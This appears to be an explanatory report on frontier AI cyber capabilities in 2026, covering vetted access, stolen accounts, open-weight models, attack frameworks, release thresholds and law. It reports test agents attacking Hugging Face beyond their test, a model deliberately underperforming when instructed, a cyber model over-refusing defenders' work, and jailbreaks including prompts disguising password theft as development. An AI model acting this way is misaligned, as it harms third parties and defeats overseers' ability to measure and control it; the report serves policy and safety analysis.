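Approval removes the safeguards only for the people or projects for which an administrator has enabled Daybreak. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user also has to switch it on before making a request. Members may not use it in products for their own customers. Security vendors can instead apply to a partner programme that lets them use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026).

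### Stolen accounts and false claims

Criminals can avoid identity checks by using somebody else's account. Help Net Security reports that in one theft of AI access that Google described in November, a network of hijacked computers used leaked login details to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the access was revoked. The underground shops that resell such access also offer models with defeated safeguards.

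Account theft undermines identity checks and account bans more than it undermines filters. The identity the developer checked belongs to the victim, and closing the account hurts the victim while the thief moves on to another. The filters on an ordinary stolen account still work, but an account with vetted access has weaker filters or none, so its theft is more dangerous.

This explains many of the technical conditions in the two schemes. A thief can't copy a physical security key over the internet. Anthropic has required Defense members to replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days, so a stolen API key stops working within a week. But the case of millions of requests in a day shows how much damage a thief could do in that time. From 15 December, Defense members may no longer use long-lived API keys.

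Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and captured the instructions of an agent designed to run on other people's models. The decoy had received more than 127,000 requests by 21 October, when they published their report. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent had about 74 tools for finding targets, exploiting common web software, stealing passwords and databases, and controlling hijacked machines. Its operators had designed it to take up to 100,000 harmful actions without human approval.

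The agent looked for exposed connections to models, including models that organisations run themselves and gateways to commercial ones. Using these connections saves the attacker money, hides the attacker's identity and avoids account bans. The agent's instructions also presented password theft as legitimate development work, in an attempt to override the models' safeguards. A filter or model that can't check such a claim has to rely on how plausible it seems.

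Symantec's evidence shows only what the operators intended. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so nobody saw whether a commercial model would have followed the instructions or whether an attack would have worked. Google's evidence of theft is stronger, but the victim pays the same whether the stolen access is used for hacking or for writing ordinary text. Neither source shows what share of AI-assisted break-ins depended on stolen accounts or on deceiving a model.

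Some attackers do gain access to hosted models. The group GTG-1002 used Claude Code in 2025, and the framework exploit_agent connected to several leading models and to models on the attacker's own machines. A developer that discovers abuse can revoke the attacker's access, which may interrupt the attack. But an attacker who has a second model ready, as exploit_agent's operator did, may lose little time.

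### The dispute over who gets access

The case for restricting access is that defenders need time to fix vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, while Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic considers the figures an undercount because they come from only some of the partners. The figures don't show how many flaws were fixed, and the extra time helps only if defenders finish repairs before attackers get a similar model.

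Access restrictions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI accepts that its filters "can also block legitimate defensive work", and Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked. Security researchers had complained about persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was built for vetted users but did not complete 43% of OpenAI's advanced test requests. OpenAI chose those requests itself, so the figure doesn't measure the share of defenders' real work that the model refused. Neither company appears to have published that share, which makes it hard to weigh the harm to defenders against the attacks prevented.

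The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports, citing TechCrunch, that some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the software company ArmorCode, made a similar complaint to SecurityBrief, saying that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". ArmorCode has vetted access to Claude and sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has an interest in presenting such access as essential.

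This argument is strongest for work that attackers can already do with unrestricted models, since blocking defenders from that work protects nobody. It is weaker for the most capable models. If Astra can build exploits that downloadable models can't, giving the unrestricted version to everyone who claims to be a researcher would also help attackers. Blue's design partly reflects this distinction by relaxing the safeguards on older and weaker models while keeping them on the newest.

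Large organisations can qualify for access more easily because they are more likely to have certificates, background checks, managed devices and a named team of attack testers. They can also pay for more computing. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues, or about $1,300 for each. To help with costs, OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source software.

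Credits don't help an organisation that has no staff to use them. Many small businesses, schools and charities rely on outside firms for security, so the rules on using a model for clients may affect them more than its price. Anthropic lets an approved firm use its models for clients after a separate review of each service, provided the firm's staff operate the model and check the results. This extends protection to organisations that could not qualify for access themselves, but only through approved firms.

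Access also depends on an organisation's country and customers. Anthropic considers the laws where the organisation operates and whether anyone could force it to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable ways to limit the spread of a dangerous tool, but they also exclude some defenders because of where they work. A foreign power company that wants Specialized access must pass a review involving the US government. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

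OpenAI lists "democratizing cyber defense" first among the five pillars of its cybersecurity plan, and both OpenAI and Anthropic widened access considerably during 2026. The companies still decide who qualifies, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Most of the published argument about these choices comes from the developers, security vendors and researchers who want access. Independent analysis of who gains and loses is scarce. It would need figures that the developers hold, such as how many applicants they reject, which countries those applicants come from, and how often an approved account is involved in an attack.

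## Open-weight models and public attack frameworks

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without the filters, identity checks and monitoring that protect hosted models. Estimates from July 2026 onwards put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Criminals and spies already use open-weight models, mostly for break-ins that take much less skill than the hardest benchmark tasks.

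### Why hosted controls don't carry over

Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without a filter unless they install one, has no account that the developer could close, and can ignore later fixes to its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that release is also permanent, because the developer can't recall the copies.

A downloaded open-weight model includes its trained refusals, which are part of its parameters, but the user can alter those parameters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist cleverly worded requests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals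 of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 while leaving the model able to do most of its normal work.

Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary laptop has. Many users therefore rent access from a company that hosts the model. The attacker in Unit 42's July case used DeepSeek's model through the company's own service, according to Forkast. Such a host could apply filters and close accounts, as OpenAI does, but a customer it turns away can go to another host.

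### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models. To measure how far behind each open-weight model was, it looked for a leading closed model with about the same score and counted the months between the two release dates.

One comparison used 70 short tasks of varying difficulty. Of these, 18 suit technical people with little security knowledge, 8 usually need an expert, and the rest fall in between. Each model got five attempts per task. The other comparison used simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones.

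| Open-weight model | AISI test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January–September 2025 | Internal tests | – | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

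AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, a test network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading cyber models. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

The estimate covers cyber skills only. When CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities in general, it put the model about eight months behind.

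The estimate is also backward-looking, since it measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open-weight models, not how long open-weight models will take to reach the level of today's best models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its parameters. It completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, about as many as Opus 4.6, a model five months older. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

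GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview have reached people outside its restricted programme. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could be due to chance. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

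Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in how dangerous GLM-5.3 appears. But NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reached a similar estimate of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Closed models had also improved by then. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead on CyberGym, where an agent only has to trigger a flaw. In Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

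Memorised code may make GLM-5.3 look more skilled than it is. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in Irregular's separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs examined. It might do worse on unfamiliar software, which would make the true lag longer. However, having memorised the code is an advantage when attacking known vulnerabilities in public code.

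### Which models attackers use

GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, solved 4 ExploitGym tasks in May 2026, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. Attackers have still found open-weight models useful. Help Net Security reports that the 25 operations Unit 42 studied in August and September ran on GLM-5.1's successor, GLM 5.2, and on two DeepSeek models. None of the models refused, and the attackers got into 10 organisations or took their data.

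GLM 5.2 was better than GLM 5.1, but it scored only 24% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, below Kimi K3. The attackers rarely needed the skill that ExploitBench tests. Besides weak passwords and old published flaws, Help Net Security lists exposed cloud services and a common website fault, failing to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record.

GLM-5.2 was competitive with closed models on this last kind of flaw. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep scored models on how many such flaws they found and how many of their reports were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. A model can therefore be far behind at attacking browsers and still be good enough for many ordinary break-ins.

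A more skilled model wouldn't always have helped the attacker, either. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that in the July case, the agent found 84 servers running the AI tool Langflow and downloaded a published exploit for it. Only one server looked vulnerable, and the attack failed because that server lacked the settings the exploit needed.

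The model's skill still makes some difference. The attackers in Unit 42's report apparently turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro after the weaker V4 Flash failed. Harder attacks are also becoming cheaper. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, built a working exploit by combining a recently published Chrome flaw with another known flaw. The exploit took eight hours to build, required 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40.

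The table lists the models and agent frameworks used in five campaigns. The last, a case from the security company Deepwatch, involved government systems in Asia.

| Campaign | Model | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, July | DeepSeek | Hermes Agent |
| Unit 42, August–September | GLM 5.2 (13 operations), DeepSeek V4 Flash (8), DeepSeek V4 Pro (4) | Cairn |
| NorForge, online shops | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Cairn |
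| CrowdStrike, Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek, with an unidentified commercial model | ARTEX |
| Deepwatch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code |

Attackers may have chosen these models for their price as much as for their weak safeguards. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that one Vapor Panda intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At AISI's rates, that many tokens would cost roughly $17 with V4 Pro and $1,190 with Opus.

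The attackers may not have needed a downloadable model. The July attacker used DeepSeek's hosted service, and Help Net Security doesn't report where the models in Unit 42's later case ran. Weak controls at the companies hosting these models may have mattered more than the public release of the models' parameters.

### Forescout's tests

The security company Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models (underground models circulate among criminals). Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2025, 55% of the models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, all completed the research tasks and half built working exploits on their own. The two most capable were Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

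Forescout sells protection against such attacks, so alarming results help its business. Kimi K2.5 solved only 18% of the flaws in the corrected CVE-Bench on a single try, so Forescout's exploit tasks were probably fairly easy. The improvement in one year is still large and fits AISI's finding that open-weight models are catching up.

Forescout also used a public framework called RAPTOR, with its own additions, to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, a program for managing access to public Wi-Fi. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already checked by hand.

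### Public frameworks and their authors

An attacker who uses a public framework doesn't have to build the software around the model. iTnews reports that, in several cases, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged cloud access in under three hours.

Developers of these frameworks have responded to misuse in different ways. ARTEX's developer withdrew its code, but translated copies and a commercial edition remain available. Cairn is a general-purpose tool, as its developer says, but its standard instructions discourage models from refusing tasks, which makes it more convenient for attackers. HexStrike AI connects models to more than 150 security tools. In 2025, people on criminal forums claimed to have used it on NetScaler flaws within hours of their disclosure. Its creator, Muhammad Osama, told iTnews that it lets AI "think strategically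 about cybersecurity".

Limits on frameworks would probably have little effect on determined attackers, who could use general-purpose agents such as Hermes Agent and Claude Code instead. A rule broad enough to cover those agents would also cover much ordinary programming software. In Peng and colleagues' tests, two general coding agents did better than most of the specialised frameworks. Code-hosting sites could still remove kits used mainly for crime. This would inconvenience beginners, but it would also take free tools away from legitimate testers, and anyone who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it.

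### The case for openness

Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to uncover a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in two companies' tests of security investigation and flaw-finding, and cost roughly half as much to run.

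A hospital or power company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential code or records to an outside firm. The developer can't change or withdraw that copy, or decide that the user no longer qualifies for it. This matters most to defenders that vetted-access schemes serve badly, such as independent researchers and organisations in excluded countries. Some safety research, including work by AISI staff, also requires access to a model's parameters.

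Restrictions in one country may achieve little on their own. The leading open-weight models in these tests all come from China, so if the United States or Britain stopped its own developers from releasing such models, attackers could keep using GLM and DeepSeek. Defenders there would have to choose between foreign open-weight models and closed ones. A new rule also can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Nathan Lambert, an AI expert whom traeai quotes, sees GLM-5.3 as a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities.

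Supporters of openness can also argue that a new model does little harm if attackers already have one almost as good. This is a strong argument about any single release, but it could justify a long series of releases whose small gains in capability add up to a large one. It also assumes that the new model is only slightly better than existing ones. GLM-5.3 fit that assumption poorly, because it built exploits that earlier open-weight models could not.

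A developer can't undo a release that turns out to be too early. If it waits too long instead, it can still release the model later, although defenders lose the use of it in the meantime.

### Testing, delays and duties on hosts

Testing before release lets a developer find dangerous skills while it can still act on them. The joint test of Kimi K3 showed that governments can run such tests quickly, although the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few evaluations. A useful test has to include a copy of the model with its refusals removed, because attackers can make one. But testing does not prevent a developer from releasing a model, even after it publishes worrying results.

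Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company competes with Z.ai, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills.

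At least some attackers now use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could be legally required to monitor accounts and filter requests. Defenders could still run the same models privately. The requirements wouldn't affect attackers who own suitable hardware or steal access to somebody else's, and a Western law would have little force over hosts in China. The requirements would also become less useful as smaller models improve, because more attackers could run a capable model themselves.

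Of these measures, pre-release testing and a short delay restrict defenders the least, and rules for hosts seem better suited to the 2026 attacks than limits on frameworks. A lasting ban on releasing the strongest models would prevent more misuse if every leading developer obeyed it, but it would restrict defenders the most and would need China's agreement.

### What a few months buy

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave its partners a head start of nearly five months before GLM-5.3's parameters came out. A simple calculation shows how much protection such a head start could give.

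If fixes are ready on the first day and half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive them every *h* months, the share still vulnerable after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Time for half the machines to get the fix | Still open after 2 weeks | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | 6% | 1% |
| 12 months | 97% | 79% | 67% |

Four months is therefore a long time for software that updates itself, such as a browser, but not for equipment whose owners rarely update it. According to VulnCheck, about 30% of the flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year, which suggests that slow repair is common.

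Fixes aren't ready on the first day because sorting real flaws from false alarms takes time. The CyberGym researchers had to review 759 crashes by hand to confirm nine zero-days, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai's two-week window could let a few partners, but hardly anyone else, find and repair urgent flaws in their own systems.

No single developer can decide how long the head start lasts. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted, but its partners' exclusive advantage shrank as soon as Z.ai released a comparable model. A longer delay wouldn't have protected the organisations that the attackers Unit 42 described broke into by guessing passwords, because those attacks succeeded with models that were already public.

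## Release thresholds, reporting and law

Testing a model before release protects people only if some result would make the developer delay or restrict the release. OpenAI includes such results in its safety framework, which has two levels of cyber risk, High and Critical. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 because it couldn't rule that level out. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, after the model built exploits for a browser and an operating system.

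OpenAI defines these levels, runs most of the tests and judges the results itself. The levels also fit many of the 2026 attacks poorly, because the attackers relied on many cheap attempts by weaker models. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to publish how they handle such risks, but let them choose the levels.

### From a test score to a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests, each with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for deeper tests by experts.

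For a model that has reached a level, staff also report how it could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent this. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The leadership can therefore release a model with a high score if they are satisfied with the safeguards.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has committed to |
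|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Strong safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

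The definitions don't specify how many counts as "many" or how to test whether a system is "hardened". OpenAI's descriptions of the levels have also varied. In December 2025 it described High models as able to write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The ability to write such exploits is close to the framework's definition of Critical.

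The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This exception could become important as open-weight models catch up.

OpenAI's threshold depends on which tasks a model can do, but other developers use different approaches. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, has one level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, listed cyber operations as an area to investigate and set no level that would trigger fixed safeguards.

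### GPT-5.3-Codex: a level OpenAI couldn't rule out

OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It measured exploitation with security competitions, whole attacks with a set of simulated networks called Cyber Range, and consistency with CVE-Bench.

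GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than real operations. It applied the High safeguards anyway, although it could not "be certain" that the model had High-level abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more certain in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

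The model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in the competitions. On CVE-Bench it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for High. With 34 tasks and three runs of each, that gap of three percentage points is about three runs out of 102. If OpenAI judged consistency mainly by CVE-Bench, its judgment could have been the result of chance.

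Cyber Range showed a clearer improvement, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. But a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 10% chance per try would pass 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81. Passing 12 of 15 scenarios therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the model's attacks succeed.

Outside testers at Irregular found less cause for alarm. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of their multi-stage scenarios. It averaged 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, slightly below two earlier OpenAI models, though those ran in different agent software. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating a "conservative deployment posture". The caution seems reasonable for a hosted model, because OpenAI can loosen filters later if they prove unnecessary. OpenAI soon extended the same precautions beyond coding products with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it describes as its first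 general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, a level none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

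By then OpenAI's models had nearly maxed out the competitions and CVE-Bench, the tests behind the High rating, so OpenAI retired them. The strongest evidence for a Critical rating came from the tests on a browser and an operating system, in which OpenAI's experts could supervise and check the model but not give it ideas. Another new test, Sandbox Bench, contained 22 challenges, nearly all involving zero-days, based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

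The published evidence doesn't clearly meet the definition. One browser and one operating system are too few to count as "many" systems, and OpenAI says its own security doesn't depend on the software in Sandbox Bench. Irregular saw Astra exploit new flaws in a widely used database and in a browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was off. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

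AISI's results on the simulated network Zero Energy fit the other part of the definition better, because Astra completed the attack without a list of steps and Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never did. The network had no active defenders, so it is still unclear whether it was hardened in OpenAI's sense. But the two ratings seem to reflect a real difference in ability.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until standards exist. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 28 August, four days before it announced the rating, it restarted the large run it had paused, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. In 2025 it had expected to revise the framework before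 any model reached this level, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in mid-August that the new version was still in preparation.

A model could also stay below a threshold by doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform in tests without being caught, it succeeded. They report no sign that it did this unprompted in the cyber tests, and a model already at the top level has no higher rating to avoid. The finding matters more for a future model that scores just below a threshold, because its developer would need to tell whether it lacked the ability or was holding back.

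### When every model passes the test

A developer can use a test to rule out a dangerous ability only as long as models fail it. A model that fails CVE-Bench probably can't run a sophisticated campaign, but once nearly every new model passes, a pass no longer separates dangerous models from others. The developer then has to assume the model has the dangerous ability, as OpenAI did in February, or find a harder test.

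Harder tests also become too easy quickly. ExploitBench came out in May, and by September Astra had a perfect score even at its lowest reasoning setting. Astra still has room to improve on Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human estimates of difficulty are an unreliable basis for a threshold.

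Expert-led tests on real products avoid the ceiling, because there is always a better protected product to try. But outsiders can't repeat them while the developer withholds the product names to protect users. OpenAI could partly solve this by publishing the CVE numbers once the makers have fixed the flaws. Other researchers could then confirm that the flaws were real and judge how well protected the targets had been.

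### When the test ran without safeguards

Developers switch safeguards off when they measure a model's ability, because an attacker may find a way round them. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available agent software, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The release decision also requires measuring how much of this ability users can reach with safeguards on.

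A model's test results can differ greatly depending on its safeguards. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under its standard safeguards and 92% under the relaxed Daybreak Blue settings. Readers who saw only the lower figure would underestimate what someone who stole the model could do, while those who saw only the higher one would overestimate the danger from an ordinary account.

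Testers also have to attack the safeguards, because a refusal rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how well they withstand a determined user. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had four private companies attack Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it then added protections against them.

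### When harm comes from many cheap attempts

OpenAI set the High level partly out of concern that AI will increase the volume of existing attacks, but the tests mostly measure how hard a target the model can compromise. The attacker in NorForge's study broke into about 100 online shops using what was probably an inexpensive DeepSeek model, much less capable than the best closed models.

Halving the cost of an attempt helps such an attacker as much as doubling the success rate, but a benchmark that reports only success rates would not show the drop in cost. To measure this danger, a developer could test a model on a large sample of ordinary, weakly protected systems and report the expected number of intrusions per $1,000. By NorForge's estimates, the attacker targeting the online shops achieved about 20 intrusions per $1,000.

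OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal duties, sorts cyber risk into three tiers. The upper two closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. The examples for the lowest tier include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations", so much of what agents did in 2026 could fall into that tier.

The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are a poor guide to everyday crime, though OpenAI can reply that the framework is meant for catastrophes. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hundred break-ins would have to cost well over $1 billion each to reach the dollar figure. OpenAI also monitors accounts for repeated attacks, but that helps only with attackers who use its models.

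### What a release report should state

Outsiders need to know the test conditions to judge a success rate, so a release report should state what information the agent had, how many tries and how large a budget it got, which defences and safeguards were on, and what counted as a success. In earlier tests, changing any of these conditions could change the result substantially.

The table checks OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra against this list, going by how they describe the main cyber tests.

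| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Information given | Clear: on CVE-Bench, no description of the flaw and no source code | Clear for ExploitBench and ExploitGym |
| Tries | Clear for all three tests | Clear for ExploitBench (best of five), missing for ExploitGym |
| Budget | Given for Irregular's tests (1,000 turns), missing for OpenAI's own | Hours and number of sub-agents for the browser test; a token limit of unstated size for ExploitGym |
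| Defences | Clear: the simulated networks lack the monitoring of a hardened target | Clear for ExploitBench and the browser, missing for ExploitGym |
| Safeguards | Missing from the test descriptions | Unclear for the benchmarks; *Path to Astra* says its charts show the model with Daybreak Blue access |
| Definition of success | Clear | Clear, including the second agent that checks ExploitGym results |

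Both cards disclose more than a headline score, and OpenAI volunteers some damaging details, such as the likely memorisation behind Astra's perfect ExploitBench result. The most serious gap is the missing information on whether ExploitGym's defences were on when Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks. They were off in the original study's main runs, and Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its 157 successes when they were turned on. If they were also off for Astra, and turning them on removed the same share of its successes, its rate would fall to about 12%. Astra would probably lose fewer, but a reader can't tell how many.

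Daybreak Blue access relaxes the filters but leaves many of the model's trained refusals in place, and a refusal normally counts as a failure. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model that almost never refuses, so a report should give the number of refusals next to the score.

A report should also say who ran each test and on which version of the model. Irregular tested both models with its own tasks, so its results are separate evidence of the models' abilities but don't check OpenAI's scores. To check those scores, an outside group would have to rerun some of OpenAI's tests or read the agents' records.

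### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires these companies to test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this and names cyber offence as one of the risks to assess.

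California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the usual reporting time to 72 hours.

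These laws don't set a test score at which a developer must withhold a model. California instead can fine companies up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own promises, which gives developers some reason to keep those promises vague.

OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under California law. That framework rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The commitment to halt development at the Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says may go beyond what the law requires, so California may not be able to enforce that commitment in the same way.

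The legal definition of a catastrophe is broader than OpenAI's. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while OpenAI's threshold for losses is hundreds of billions of dollars. But the legal definition requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a hundred break-ins cost $10 million each, the losses would total $1 billion, and a regulator would still have to decide whether the break-ins counted as one incident.

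The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might circumvent its controls. Most of the framework may therefore not apply to a dangerous test of an unreleased model.

### Rules for the tests themselves

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows why that gap matters. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems while being tested on ExploitGym. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But testers need to remove those safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so they have to rely on isolation and monitoring to prevent such attacks.

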